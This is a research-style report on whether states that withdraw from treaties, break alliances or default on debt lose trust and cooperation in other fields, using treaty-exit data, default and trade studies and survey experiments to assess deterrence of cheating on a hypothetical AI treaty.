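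A treaty's other members react more strongly when a major power leaves than when a minor one does. Schmidt attributes this to publicity, since members also react more to exits from large treaties and from the founding charters of international organizations. This is encouraging for deterring cheating on an AI treaty, because the states most able to race for advanced AI are great powers. But the study found no statistically significant effect for treaties with fewer than 19 members, and it leaves out two-party treaties because the records rarely show which side ended them. A treaty between the United States and China, perhaps with a few other countries that make advanced chips, would fall outside the range in which the study found a clear effect.

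A new leader does not seem to repair the damage. Schmidt found that agreements fell by about the same amount whether or not the state that left changed leaders within six years. This counts against Brewster's suggestion that a successor with different views could repair much of the harm. But the test is crude, because it does not distinguish a handover between allies in the same party from a victory by an opponent who had promised to rejoin the treaty.

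### Which exits affect other fields

Schmidt puts economic and security treaties in one group because a departure from either can directly hurt the remaining members, who may lose a market or face a rival that no longer accepts limits. Environmental and human rights treaties form the other group. Leaving an environmental treaty harms members and non-members alike, while leaving a human rights treaty affects the state's own people most.

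Exits from each group of treaties reduced later cooperation within that group. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced the number of environmental and human rights treaties that members joined with the leaver. The reverse effect was much weaker and may not come from the exits at all, since one of the false-date checks showed members already pulling back beforehand. As far as Schmidt knew, this was the first statistical evidence that a state that ends a commitment in one issue area loses cooperation in others. The result is consistent with Downs and Jones, who expected trade and security breaches to have the widest effects.

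Two details weaken this evidence. First, many treaties belong to more than one field. A fishing agreement, for example, might count as both economic and environmental. When Schmidt drops the treaties that belong to both groups, the number of economic and security exits falls from 129 to 77, and the effects across groups become smaller. Second, only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic ones, so the result for the combined group mostly reflects economic treaties.

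The grouping also makes it impossible to tell whether a state that breaks a security agreement loses trade agreements, because the study puts security and trade in the same group and counts any such loss as an effect within the group. This comparison matters most for Arvia, the invented state that cheats on an AI treaty. The spillover the study measures runs from economic and security treaties to those on human rights and the environment, which a state bent on winning an AI race might not miss much.

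### France and NATO in 1966

Schmidt examined one security exit in detail because there were so few to count. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France was leaving the agreement that governed the status of NATO forces on one another's territory. All 13 other parties stayed. France's decision forced the alliance to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels, and the US Secretary of Defense estimated the cost of withdrawing American forces at 175 to 275 million dollars.

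De Gaulle had talked of leaving NATO since 1958, and its members began preparing in 1965, so nobody had reason to be surprised. Shortly before the announcement, the US State Department told its missions to avoid recriminations and reprisals "no matter what the temptation", but officials were still furious. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, answered de Gaulle's demand for a troop withdrawal by asking whether it also covered the Americans buried in France's military cemeteries. Under Secretary of State George Ball said de Gaulle had "repudiated a solemn agreement". According to Schmidt, senior American officials then decided to press West Germany to offer terms for keeping French troops on German soil that France could not accept, and the German chancellor welcomed the idea.

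Countries outside NATO behaved differently. The *Japan Times* published 46 articles mentioning France and NATO in March and April 1966, and Schmidt found no statement by a Japanese official in any of them. The Soviet ambassador in Paris said the Soviet Union would happily sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. Over the next three years, NATO members joined fewer treaties with France than non-members did, compared with the earlier pattern.

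The episode is good evidence that members take a lawful and expected departure personally, but weaker evidence about what outsiders believed. The Soviet Union had good reason to welcome a split in NATO, whatever it thought of French promises, and Japanese officials could have had doubts without telling a newspaper. The case also departs from the general pattern, because NATO members seem to have blamed de Gaulle more than France. Many of them had believed that they could wait him out, and their cooperation with France had recovered by 1972, two years after his death.

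Some of France's partners also found the quarrel useful. Britain used France's isolation to revive its bid to join the European Economic Community, and the United States used it to help complete a round of GATT trade talks. A state that breaks with its partners can do worse in other negotiations because those partners see a chance to gain, even if they don't distrust it.

### Damaged relations or a damaged reputation?

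Schmidt argues that reputation does not explain why states cooperate less with a state that leaves a treaty, because only the treaty's other members do so. Withdrawals are public, so if leaving showed that a state was unreliable, non-members would learn this too and would also cooperate less. Schmidt concludes that members are reacting to their own experience, because the leaver abandoned an obligation they shared and left them with the burden. Reactions to the American exit from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal followed this pattern. Iran's president said the exit had destroyed mutual trust, while Japan, which was not a party, expressed concern about the deal's future without criticising the United States.

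The gap between members and non-members is narrower for small treaties than for large ones. This is evidence against the explanation that withdrawals are public only in a formal sense and members are simply the ones who notice them. Schmidt points out that outsiders would be least likely to notice exits from small treaties, so the gap should be widest there if that explanation were right.

A stronger objection is that in 220 of the 222 cases, the timing of the exit complied with the treaty's own withdrawal clause. Lawful withdrawal gives an outsider such as Corvane little new reason for doubt, and Schmidt acknowledges that leaving openly instead of cheating may even suggest respect for the law. We would therefore expect non-members to stay calm even if they cared a great deal about a state's reputation for compliance, so their calm does not show that they would react the same way to a state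 caught cheating.

The evidence that non-members don't react is also weaker than the evidence that members do. Schmidt compared non-members' behaviour before and after each exit and found no significant change. But the comparison has no control group, and Schmidt warns against reading it causally. Non-members might have joined more treaties with the departing state if it had not left, and the comparison would miss that loss. When a major power left, non-members' ratifications did fall slightly.

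Part of the disagreement is about how to define reputation. If Iran's leaders trust American promises less because the United States left an agreement with them, the United States has a worse reputation for compliance in Iran, even if its reputation in Japan is unchanged. On this definition, Schmidt has found a reputation that depends on who suffered, so it is segmented by relationship as well as by issue area. Guzman left open whether reputations differ between pairs of countries.

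Still, the fields in which members pull back suggest that careful distrust is not the only cause. Under Downs and Jones's test, a distrustful state should protect itself where another breach would hurt it. A government that ratifies a human rights treaty hardly depends on the leaver's compliance, so staying out gives it little protection and does little to punish the leaver. The cuts Schmidt observes in these fields look more like the result of a cooler relationship, with fewer joint projects of every kind, than like self-protection or a linkage penalty.

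The lost agreements could also come from a change of interests. The false-date checks make a gradual change unlikely, but a sudden political shift could cause a state to leave a treaty and share fewer interests with its partners in the same year. Schmidt's matching accounts for trade, power and past treaty-making, but not for alliances or region, and members of a treaty are often neighbours or allies. Only some of the 7.9% is likely to be a spillover cost in the strict sense, meaning a loss caused by reduced trust.

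*Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* (Schmidt 2024) suggests that withdrawal harms other states as well as the one that leaves. It found that after an exit, the remaining members reform the treaty more often, apparently to keep cooperation going, but similar treaties with comparable memberships see fewer reforms, and this loss more than cancels the gain. The result supports the idea that quarrels spread to other negotiations. However, this harm is poorly targeted as a deterrent because it falls on everyone, and a state that expects to win an AI race may not care that fisheries or customs rules go out of date.

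### What it costs to leave an international organization

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas study a related kind of exit, from formal organizations with a founding treaty and a permanent staff. Their *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. They see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move by governments that have failed to get their way inside the organization. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for itself and then stayed.

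Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, report that countries become less likely to sign treaties with a state that has withdrawn from an international organization. Withdrawal is also associated with worse political risk ratings, lower investor confidence and a lower chance of winning a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Risk analysts belong to no treaty, and the whole UN membership votes on Security Council seats. If withdrawal itself causes these effects, at least some outsiders, and not only fellow members, draw conclusions about the state's reliability.

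But the same research also shows that states that leave tend to be losing power and to want different policies from the other members, and either trait could make a country lose votes or investors even if others still trusted it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states withdrawing from economic organizations suffer little material harm on average, partly because governments choose when to leave and can find substitutes for what they give up. This selection affects every study of exits, since a government that expected a heavy loss probably stayed in. The average loss among states that left may therefore be smaller than the loss that the remaining members expected from leaving.

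About half of the states that withdraw later return to the same organization. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, under President Reagan and returned in 2003, then left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise organizations to stay open to such returns. That is sensible advice for preserving cooperation, but a state that expects its partners to take it back has less to fear from leaving.

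Forced suspension is closer than withdrawal to a detected violation, because the other members have judged that the state broke the rules. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, the two scholars count 101 suspensions between 1939 and 2022, almost 70% of them for coups, serious election irregularities or other political backsliding. They write that other governments often see a suspension, like a withdrawal, as a sign that a country is going back on its commitments. Almost 80% of suspended states eventually return. However, suspensions are hard to use as evidence of lost trust, because a coup would frighten investors even if no organization responded. Powerful states are also better able to avoid suspension.

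### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Recent US withdrawals are a large and very public test of this question. In 2025 the United States moved to leave the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization, UNESCO and other bodies, according to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law. On January 7, 2026, President Trump announced withdrawals from 66 more. That number somewhat overstates the break, because Good Authority counts only six formal intergovernmental organizations on the list, and some of the listed bodies, such as the UN University, have no member states. Still, the United States had previously left just 18 such organizations in its entire history, and never more than two in a year. ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) reported another withdrawal in September.

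Foreign opinion of the United States has worsened. In a spring 2026 survey of 36 countries, Pew Research Center (2026) found that a median of 23% of adults had confidence in Trump's handling of world affairs. The share of Canadians who saw the United States as a reliable partner fell from 83% in 2022 to 35% in 2026, according to Pew figures in Morning Star's *Survey finds global trust in the US has plummeted* (2026).

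Tariffs and threats against allies could explain much of what Pew found, even without the treaty exits. Haynes (2026), in *Retrenchment Signaling and the Erosion of NATO Credibility under Trump 2.0*, followed opinion for a year in five NATO countries and Russia, and in the British and German parliaments. The credibility of American commitments to NATO fell sharply. The United States had not left the alliance, so confrontational talk was apparently enough to cause the decline.

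Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate used an experiment to isolate the effect of a treaty exit, which they describe in Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026). They told some Argentines about the American exit from the Paris agreement and gave others only background information. The news slightly weakened concern about the climate but had no meaningful effect on support for the agreement, for international law or for other international institutions. This is reassuring about the survival of treaties, but the experiment did not measure whether people still trusted American promises. IDDRI, a French policy institute, also noted after the January announcement that no other country had yet followed the United States out of the Paris agreement.

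These results don't show whether governments are signing fewer treaties with the United States, and it will take time for treaty records to show this. Schmidt ended the main study's coverage in 2010 because states often register treaties years after concluding them. Some of the American withdrawals have not yet taken effect, including the one from the UN climate convention, which is expected in early 2027 after a year's notice (The Nation, 2026). If the 7.9% estimate holds, a typical partner would sign about one fewer treaty every six years, too small a drop to detect by the end of 2026.

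### From leaving to cheating

A state caught cheating might lose more than these figures suggest. The UN's records rarely include states that stop complying without giving notice, but do include withdrawals from treaties that hardly mattered. Schmidt expects both to make the estimated effect too small. Deceived partners would presumably be angrier than partners given a year's notice, and outsiders would be judging a broken promise rather than an announced withdrawal.

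There are also reasons to expect a weaker reaction. The treaty survived in all 222 cases, and part of Schmidt's explanation is that members distance themselves from a state that leaves by publicly defending the treaty. If Belmar and the others declare the AI treaty dead and start their own training runs, they will have no treaty left to defend. The harm to Arvia also depends heavily on how many countries joined, if mostly members react. In a treaty between only Arvia and Belmar, the reaction would come mainly from Belmar, which was already Arvia's rival.

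It is also unclear how much a missing ratification matters, since Schmidt counts a minor technical convention the same as a major trade agreement. A government that distrusts one party to a multilateral treaty still has good reason to join, because staying out would mean giving up cooperation with all the other parties. It may instead protect itself by demanding better terms. If Corvane makes Arvia pay for outside inspectors as a condition of a customs deal, Arvia suffers a loss that a count of multilateral ratifications would not include.

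## Do alliance breakers and defaulting debtors lose partners, in their own field and in others?

States that break alliances gain fewer new allies for a time, and governments that default usually pay more to borrow. Few stay isolated for long. Losses in other fields are much harder to find, partly because few researchers have looked for them.

Broken alliances and debt defaults are closer to cheating on an AI treaty than Schmidt's treaty exits are, since nearly all of those exits were lawful. But unlike Arvia's hidden training run, they mostly happen in the open, so other states seldom have to decide whether an accusation is true.

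### What counts as breaking an alliance

States usually keep their alliance promises in war, and most breaches happen at other times. *Previous commitments & future promises* (Kimball and Alatassi, 2009) cites earlier research in which states kept 74.5% of their alliance promises when a conflict triggered them. In the paper's own data, states broke 66 alliances, only 15 of them during a war.

Much of the later work uses a list of two-party alliances by the political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel. Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, count 71 violations in it between 1919 and 1989, about 26% of the 272 alliances active in those years. A state counts as a violator if it clearly breaks the terms, declares the alliance over on its own, or cuts diplomatic relations with its ally. When none of these happened, the list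 follows most experts on who ended the alliance. It leaves out alliances with three or more members because blame is harder to assign in them. The recorded violations stop in 1989 because states have ended hardly any alliances since, so they offer little evidence of how partners have reacted since the Cold War.

### Fewer new allies, for about fifteen years

In *The Costs of Reneging*, Gibler (2008) recorded whether a state's current leader had broken an alliance, and found that leaders who had were less likely to form new ones. Their record also affected how often their states became involved in military disputes. Gibler studied alliances because a treaty sets out what each member must do, so outsiders can tell whether members kept their promises. Earlier studies of reputation mostly looked at crises, which are poor evidence because they tend to arise where a challenger already doubts the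 defender, and because leaders often word their threats vaguely.

Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, assigned reputation to the state rather than its leader and gave older breaches less weight. Using alliances from 1816 to 2000, they found that a reputation for keeping agreements significantly raised a state's chance of joining later alliances. Since Gibler assigned reputation to leaders, the result probably doesn't depend on that choice.

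How much a breach damages a state's reputation seems to depend on what other states were doing at the time. LeVeck and Narang (2017) argue in *How International Reputation Matters* that others learn little about a state from its breach when many states are abandoning their allies together, and much more when few are. They therefore give a violation more weight if violations were rare in the region. On their measure, Mali scores 6 for breaking an alliance in 1960, and Malta scores 81 for breaking one in 1987. Guzman's threshold model has the same logic.

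The results depend on the weighting. The online appendix to *How International Reputation Matters* covers 4,794 observations, each of one state in one year. A plain count of past violations was only weakly related to gaining a new alliance, and the relationship lost statistical significance once the analysis allowed for the time since the state's last new alliance. The weighted score, however, predicted fewer new alliances in every version of the main analysis.

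Each extra point on that score lowers the odds of a new alliance by about 1%. Britain scores 68 for a violation in 1975, and the United States scores 11 for one in 1980. A state with Britain's record would therefore have odds about 43% lower than an otherwise identical state with the American record. The published coefficient is rounded, so the gap could be anywhere from 25% to almost 60%.

Major-power status can offset even the worst record in the table. It multiplies the odds of a new alliance by about four, which on the same rounded figures offsets about 140 points of unreliability. The highest score is 113, for France after its fourth violation.

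The American entry also suggests that the underlying list mixes lawful and unlawful conduct. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in January 1980, after giving the year's notice that the treaty required. If this is the violation in the table, a lawful withdrawal has been counted as a violation. Including such cases probably makes the average penalty smaller than the penalty for a plain breach.

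The penalty for a single violation also fades. A state's chance of gaining a new alliance drops at once, then rises for about 15 years. Most governments are in office for much less time than that, so Brewster's point applies, and much of the loss would fall on their successors. It is less clear whether successors get a fresh start. In a smaller set of 2,217 observations, a leader's own record of violations predicted fewer alliances. The state's record did too, but not after the analysis controlled for the time since the last violation.

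### Forgiveness or worse terms?

Kimball and Alatassi doubt that alliance breakers suffer much. They looked at 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950 and checked which formed another after 1949. Of the 18 that had broken an alliance, 17 formed a new one, compared with 31 of the 42 that had not broken one. They conclude that other states forgive cheaters, especially weak ones that lacked the means to keep their promises.

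Their country table suggests a different reading, that the 12 states that formed no new alliance may not have needed another ally. All 12 were in Latin America or the Caribbean, and most of that region had just joined a common defence pact, the Rio Treaty of 1947. Outside the region, every state in the sample formed a new alliance, whether or not it had broken one before, so the comparison cannot detect a moderate penalty. The violators' alliances also all ended in the 1940s, when so many states were breaking promises that LeVeck and Narang would expect each breach to do little harm to a state's reputation. The study shows that a breach rarely keeps a state out of alliances permanently, but it cannot show whether violators waited longer for allies or accepted worse terms.

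Narang and LeVeck studied whether states limit the harm a risky ally can do by bringing it into a larger alliance. Losing one ally of ten matters much less than losing an only ally. They compare this with an investor holding a risky bond in a large portfolio. As they expected, each past violation makes a state about 4% more likely to enter an alliance with several members instead of a two-party one when it gains an ally. The effect is modest, and adding the state's record to their model raises the share of variation explained by only one percentage point.

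States with unreliable allies also seem to protect themselves by forming more alliances with others. For each additional violation by its least reliable ally, a state has about 5% more two-party alliances on average. Narang and LeVeck treat this result with caution, because a state with many allies is more likely to have an unreliable one.

The Soviet Union is an exception to the general pattern. It had broken five alliances by 1945, as many as any state in the data. Yet in both 1967 and 1970 it held 12 two-party alliances at once, more than any other state between 1919 and 2001. Several of its allies were Eastern European governments that depended on Soviet power and had little freedom to refuse, so their alliances are not evidence that they trusted it.

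Narang and LeVeck also find that, within alliances of several members, the less reliable ones tend to have greater military strength. They think the strength compensates partners for the risk, as a high interest rate compensates the buyer of a risky bond. But earlier research that Kimball and Alatassi review found that major powers break alliances more often, probably because others find it hard to punish them. Strong states may simply have worse records and remain attractive as partners anyway. Either explanation gives less reason to expect spillover to deter the states most able to race for advanced AI.

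Partners can also protect themselves by writing stricter terms. Mattes (2012), in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design*, studied two-party alliances from 1919 to 2001. When a prospective member had broken an alliance before, states of similar strength tended to write stricter treaties. They defined more precisely when each side had to act, tied the alliance to other matters, or set up joint military institutions. These provisions are burdensome, so a past violation can hurt a state even if it loses no treaties.

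Mattes expected no such effect in alliances between strong and weak states, and the data generally support her. A major power may see no need for stricter terms, while its weaker partner wants them but cannot insist. The earlier example of Corvane and its food inspectors needs the same qualification. If Corvane needs the customs agreement more than Arvia does, it may distrust Arvia and still sign on the old terms, in which case Arvia would lose nothing despite its damaged reputation.

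### What a default costs a borrower

Lenders can charge a government more interest when they doubt it will repay. Tomz (2007), in *Reputation and International Cooperation*, examined three centuries of loans to governments. In his theory, investors think some governments pay even in hard times, others pay only in good times, and a few default even when they could easily pay. Investors change their minds about a government when it acts unexpectedly for the circumstances. New borrowers pay more until they have a record, and governments in default find it hard to borrow again until they settle with their creditors. As with alliances, a default during a worldwide depression reveals less about a government than one during a boom.

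Tomz also considered whether governments repay because they fear retaliation. Argentina kept paying its foreign bondholders in the 1930s while most of Latin America defaulted. Britain bought much of Argentina's beef and could have retaliated by buying less. But Argentina also paid American bondholders, and the United States had far less trade to threaten. Tomz found little evidence that creditor governments enforced debts with gunboats or trade sanctions. Lending is therefore one of the better cases for reputation at work, though the reputation is for repaying debts and the people who act on it are lenders.

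Studies disagree on whether lenders hold past defaults against a government. Lindert and Morton (1989), in *How Sovereign Debt Has Worked*, concluded that investors paid little attention to a government's repayment record. One reason for the disagreement may be that defaults differ greatly in size. Cruces and Trebesch (2013), in *Sovereign Defaults*, calculated how much investors lost in 180 debt restructurings by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. Governments that imposed larger losses paid higher interest afterwards and took longer to return to the market. This pattern would be easy to miss in a study that counts a brief delay and a near-total loss as the same event. However, the governments that imposed the largest losses were often in the deepest trouble, so lenders would have worried about their finances even without the default.

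Investment treaties, in which governments promise not to seize foreign companies' property or treat them unfairly, provide similar evidence. A company can often take a complaint to arbitration at the World Bank Group's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). Allee and Peinhardt (2011), in *Contingent Credibility*, found that signing such treaties increased foreign investment only in countries that did not later face an ICSID case. Investment fell in countries that did face one, and fell further in those that lost.

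This result helps with the problem of proof, because an accusation alone seems to do some damage, though an adverse ruling from a recognised tribunal does more. If the same were true of an AI treaty, Arvia would begin to lose trust before any inspector had finished a report. But companies have a direct financial interest in following ICSID cases, while a customs official in Corvane might know nothing about an AI dispute. The result may also overstate the effect of the breach. Investors brought dozens of claims against Argentina after its economy collapsed in 2001, and the collapse itself gave other investors good reason to stay away.

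A case against one government can draw reactions from companies in many countries, including companies whose home states have no part in the dispute. Schmidt found no comparable reaction by outsiders when states left treaties. Exposure may explain the difference, since a foreign company that puts a factory in Argentina depends directly on the Argentine government's conduct.

### Why a reputation limited to debt may not be enough

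Economists have a more basic reason to ask whether a default affects other relationships. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argue that losing access to loans may not hurt a government much. A defaulter can invest the money it would have repaid and draw on those savings in bad years. If the savings earn the normal market return, they can replace future loans. Concern about its reputation among lenders then gives the government no reason to repay, and lenders who understand this will not lend.

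Cole and Kehoe (1998), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, answer that the government may need people other than lenders to trust it. Their model separates partial reputations, which affect one relationship, from a general reputation, which affects them all. These correspond closely to segmented and single reputations. In an illustration with invented numbers, a government wants to borrow 50 a year for three years to build railways, repaying each loan at the end of the year. After that it will not need to borrow again.

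1. At the end of the third year, the government owes 50. If it defaults, it keeps the 50 and loses only the chance to borrow, which it no longer wants. An opportunistic government defaults.
2. Lenders foresee this and refuse to lend in the third year.
3. The second year is now the last in which the government could borrow, so the same reasoning applies to it, and then to the first. The government gets no loans at all, even though it would have gained from borrowing in every year.

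Now suppose the government also depends on foreign engineering firms that do their work before it pays them. This arrangement has no end date and is worth 4 a year to the government, or 80 today at an interest rate of 5% (4 divided by 0.05). If the firms would stop trusting the government after a default, defaulting in the third year would gain it 50 and cost it 80. The government therefore repays, and because lenders can expect this, they lend in all three years.

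In Cole and Kehoe's account, outsiders are unsure whether a government is honest, meaning that it keeps its promises even when breaking them would benefit it. A default shows that it isn't. As with Corvane and the food certificates, this gives the firms a reason to leave only if they think the same trait determines whether a government repays its debts and whether it honors its contracts. Otherwise they stay, and lending breaks down as in the first three steps.

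Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. If the government would lose half of its business with the engineers by defaulting, that loss of 40 would be too small to make it repay 50, but lenders could still safely lend it up to 40. Partial spillover therefore supports promises when the gain from breaking them is small enough.

A state that expects to win an AI race is in much the same position as the government that wants no more loans. In the model, only a relationship with lasting value outside the field can keep such a government honest. This is perhaps the clearest explanation of why spillover could matter so much. But the model assumes that distrust carries over, without evidence that real partners behave like the engineers. The result also fails if the gain from cheating exceeds the value of all the other relationships.

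### From unpaid debts to lost trade

Rose (2005), in *One Reason Countries Pay their Debts*, tested whether countries that default on their debts also lose trade. He used fifty years of trade figures for more than 150 countries, and identified defaults by the dates on which debtors renegotiated their loans with the Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments. His model predicts how much two countries would normally trade from factors such as their size and the distance between them, and it allows for lending programmes by the International Monetary Fund. After a renegotiation, trade between the debtor and its creditors was about 8% a year lower than expected for around 15 years.

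An effect of this size would matter to most governments. If a debtor normally does 10 billion dollars of trade a year with its creditors, an 8% shortfall lasting 15 years would add up to 12 billion dollars in lost trade. The cost to the country would be much smaller, since it could sell some of the goods elsewhere or use them at home.

Rose suggests two explanations. Creditors might restrict trade to deter other defaults, which would be a linkage penalty. Or exporters and importers might lose the short-term credit they rely on. That could be a spillover cost, if banks stopped trusting the country's firms because its government had defaulted. But firms could also lose credit because they were close to bankruptcy themselves, in which case the government's reputation would have little to do with it.

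Martinez and Sandleris (2011), in *Is It Punishment?*, tested the first explanation by checking whether a defaulter's trade fell more with its creditors than with other countries, as it should if creditors were punishing it. They found that trade fell broadly and saw no sign that creditors had singled the defaulter out. This counts against a linkage penalty. A broad fall is consistent with a general loss of trust, but an economic crisis would have much the same effect, because a country short of foreign currency buys less from everybody.

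A better test would compare trade that depends on trust with trade that doesn't. If partners had lost trust in the country, sales on credit and long-term supply contracts should fall most, while sales paid for in advance should hardly change. If the country were simply poorer, its purchases should fall however it paid. Defaults without a recession would also help separate the two explanations, but governments seldom default when they can comfortably pay. Cheating on an AI treaty might provide clearer evidence than most defaults, since a state could cheat while its economy was thriving.

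### From environmental treaties to lending

Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Noneconomic Engagement and International Exchange*, asked whether countries that share environmental treaties also invest more in each other, and offered two reasons to expect it. First, environmental treaties usually impose costs now for benefits later, so governments that join them are probably patient, and patient governments are better at repaying debts. Second, a country with many such partnerships has more to lose if a default damages them. The second reason resembles Cole and Kehoe's argument, with environmental partners in place of the engineering firms.

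Rose and Spiegel compared pairs of countries by the treaties they shared and the assets they held in each other. Pairs with closer environmental ties had larger holdings, as the theory predicted. This is one of the few results that directly link environmental cooperation, which involves little commerce, to finance.

This comparison is weak evidence that breaking a promise in one field makes other states trust a country less in another. It covers only one point in time, so it cannot show what happens when a country's conduct changes. Wealthy, stable countries with effective civil services join more environmental treaties and also attract more investment. Neighbours share rivers and pollution, and they also tend to invest in each other. Statistical controls can account for distance or income, but not easily for general friendliness between two governments. Some states may cooperate in many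 fields because it suits them, even if nobody studies their record in one field before dealing with them in another.

The patience argument also has limited relevance to breaches. Even if lenders see joining a demanding treaty as a sign of reliability, the comparison measures only membership, not compliance. Some treaties also require very little, and Guzman's example of Iceland and Lesotho suggests that signing one of these should not impress anyone. To test for spillover, researchers would have to find countries caught violating environmental treaties and track foreign lending to them, comparing lenders from member countries with lenders from non-member countries, much as Schmidt did for treaty exits.

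### One field or several?

Many researchers have studied several kinds of promise, and most of their findings suggest that breaking one hurts a state's later dealings in the same field. Alliance breakers gain fewer allies or sign stricter treaties, heavy defaulters pay more interest, and governments that lose investment cases attract less investment. The effects vary with power and circumstances, and some studies find almost no effect. These findings are compatible with a fully segmented reputation, meaning a separate one for each field, because in every case the people reacting risk another breach of much the same kind.

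There is much less evidence on whether states lose partners in other fields. Besides Rose's trade figures and Rose and Spiegel's comparison, there is little beyond Schmidt's finding that exits from economic and security treaties reduced later environmental and human rights cooperation. None of these studies isolates what a state caught cheating lost in other fields because others trusted it less.

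Clear findings on spillover are lacking partly because researchers specialize in either alliances or debt, so a breach in one field rarely appears in the other's data. The lack of findings is therefore poor evidence that spillover is absent. But it also means that nobody can assume Arvia would face penalties in trade or lending for cheating on an AI treaty similar to the 15-year penalty for a broken alliance or the higher interest after a default.

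## Do people distrust a violator on unrelated subjects?

People distrust a violator on unrelated subjects to some extent, but survey experiments suggest that distrust weakens as the subject becomes less related to the breach. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a story, such as one in which a country keeps a treaty and one in which it breaks the treaty, and compare their answers. The breach should then explain any sizeable difference in trust between the groups. Treaty records and loan histories rarely allow such a clean comparison. But most respondents are ordinary citizens reacting to a few sentences of fiction, and they face no consequences for being wrong.

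### From prisoners of war to tariffs

*Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (Matthew Dale Kim, 2019) tested whether distrust spreads from one subject to another. In October 2016, 1,098 Americans read that South Korea had signed a security treaty with the United States and promised not to mistreat prisoners of war. One group read that independent monitors had found South Korea keeping the treaty. Another read that South Korea had violated it in its treatment of captured North Korean agents. Both groups then said how likely South Korea was to keep a proposed treaty protecting historical artifacts and monuments in wartime.

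Americans' belief in South Korean compliance was 23.3 percentage points lower among those who read a report of a breach than among those who read a good report. Every group read one of the two, so the drop from what Americans believed beforehand was probably smaller.

Treaties on artifacts and prisoners both belong to the law of war, so Kim had other groups read about the same breach, followed instead by a proposal for either another prisoner treaty or a treaty limiting tariffs. In November, 1,000 South Koreans read the same stories and guessed how strongly Americans would believe that South Korea would comply. The Americans' answers are first-order beliefs (what observers think of a state), while the South Koreans' are second-order beliefs (what people in that state think observers think).

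| New treaty proposed after the breach | Americans' belief in compliance | South Koreans' guess at that belief |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners of war | starting point | starting point |
| Wartime artifacts | 4.7 points higher than for prisoners | 5.9 points higher than for prisoners |
| Tariffs | 10.0 points higher than for artifacts | no significant difference from artifacts |

Kim concludes that Americans largely treat different subjects separately, which would mean that a state's reputation is partly segmented. But the experiment lacks a baseline for tariffs, because Kim never asked about a tariff treaty after South Korea had kept the prisoner treaty. If Americans would then have trusted South Korea equally on tariffs and artifacts, the breach reduced that trust by about 13 points on tariffs, more than half the loss on artifacts. If they would have trusted it 10 points more on tariffs, the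 breach did as much damage on tariffs as on artifacts. If they would have trusted it less on tariffs, the damage there could be close to zero.

Kim tried to fill this gap by asking respondents to explain their answers. Americans who read about a more distant subject were more likely to write that the old breach had little to do with the new treaty. Some respondents mentioned that certain treaties are easier to keep. Partial spillover is the most plausible reading of these explanations, but they cannot show how large it was. Even the 4.7-point difference is uncertain, because the artifact story, unlike the prisoner story, included the detail that the monitors had a good record of catching offenders.

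### Allies and rivals

South Korea is an American ally, and people may blame an ally's lapse on circumstances but a rival's on bad character. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2024) tested for this difference. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up departed from an earlier commitment, China's to a peaceful rise or Japan's to military restraint.

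Learning of the broken commitment reduced the share of Americans who were likely to believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the share fell by 5 points, just short of statistical significance. Everyone who read about China read about the same build-up, so fear of Chinese arms cannot easily explain the 18-point drop. The result is therefore better evidence than most of the historical record that people lost trust, rather than reacted to a threat.

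The survey also measured respondents' willingness to work with the Chinese or Japanese government, and the broken commitment made no significant difference for either country. People can apparently trust a state's word less and still want to deal with it on matters of common concern. If governments behave the same way, a cheater such as Arvia could lose a good deal of trust but few agreements. Its partners might still ask for inspections or payment in advance, which the survey did not measure. The question about future commitments also did not specify a subject, so respondents may have been thinking mainly of military promises.

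An earlier experiment shows that people also judge a state by its treatment of others. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, asked 1,028 Americans to advise on an invented crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. China also said it looked forward to peaceful relations. Some respondents read that China had kept a similar territorial deal with Vietnam for five years, and others read that it had pressed Vietnam for further concessions. A good record with Vietnam made China's promise of restraint more credible, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. It did not change how much they believed China's threats.

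These Americans drew conclusions from a dispute that didn't involve their country, a pattern that hardly appeared in Schmidt's data on treaty exits. But the two promises were of nearly the same kind, so the result shows distrust spreading between partners, not between subjects. Pressing Vietnam makes China look aggressive as well as unreliable, so fear may explain part of the effect. Cebul and colleagues also found that China's promises became less credible when respondents read that it had military superiority in the region, an effect roughly half as large as that of its record. A state that gains a large lead in AI might therefore face doubts about its assurances even if it had broken no treaty, and it would be a mistake to attribute all of that doubt to cheating.

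### Can a mistaken belief deter?

A government deciding whether to cheat acts on the losses it expects, which may differ from the losses it would suffer. Suppose Arvia would gain 50 by cheating and lose 30 because other states would trust it less on other subjects. Its leaders would comply if they expected to lose 60, but they would cheat if they expected to lose 10, even if the true loss were 60. Deterrence therefore depends more on how much distrust leaders expect from other states than on how much those states would actually distrust them.

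Kim thinks South Koreans may fear a wider loss of trust than their country would suffer. After the breach, Americans trusted South Korea more on tariffs than on artifacts, but South Koreans did not expect this difference. One South Korean wrote, "We already lost their trust." Citizens who expect a breach to reduce trust on other subjects may press their government to keep its treaties.

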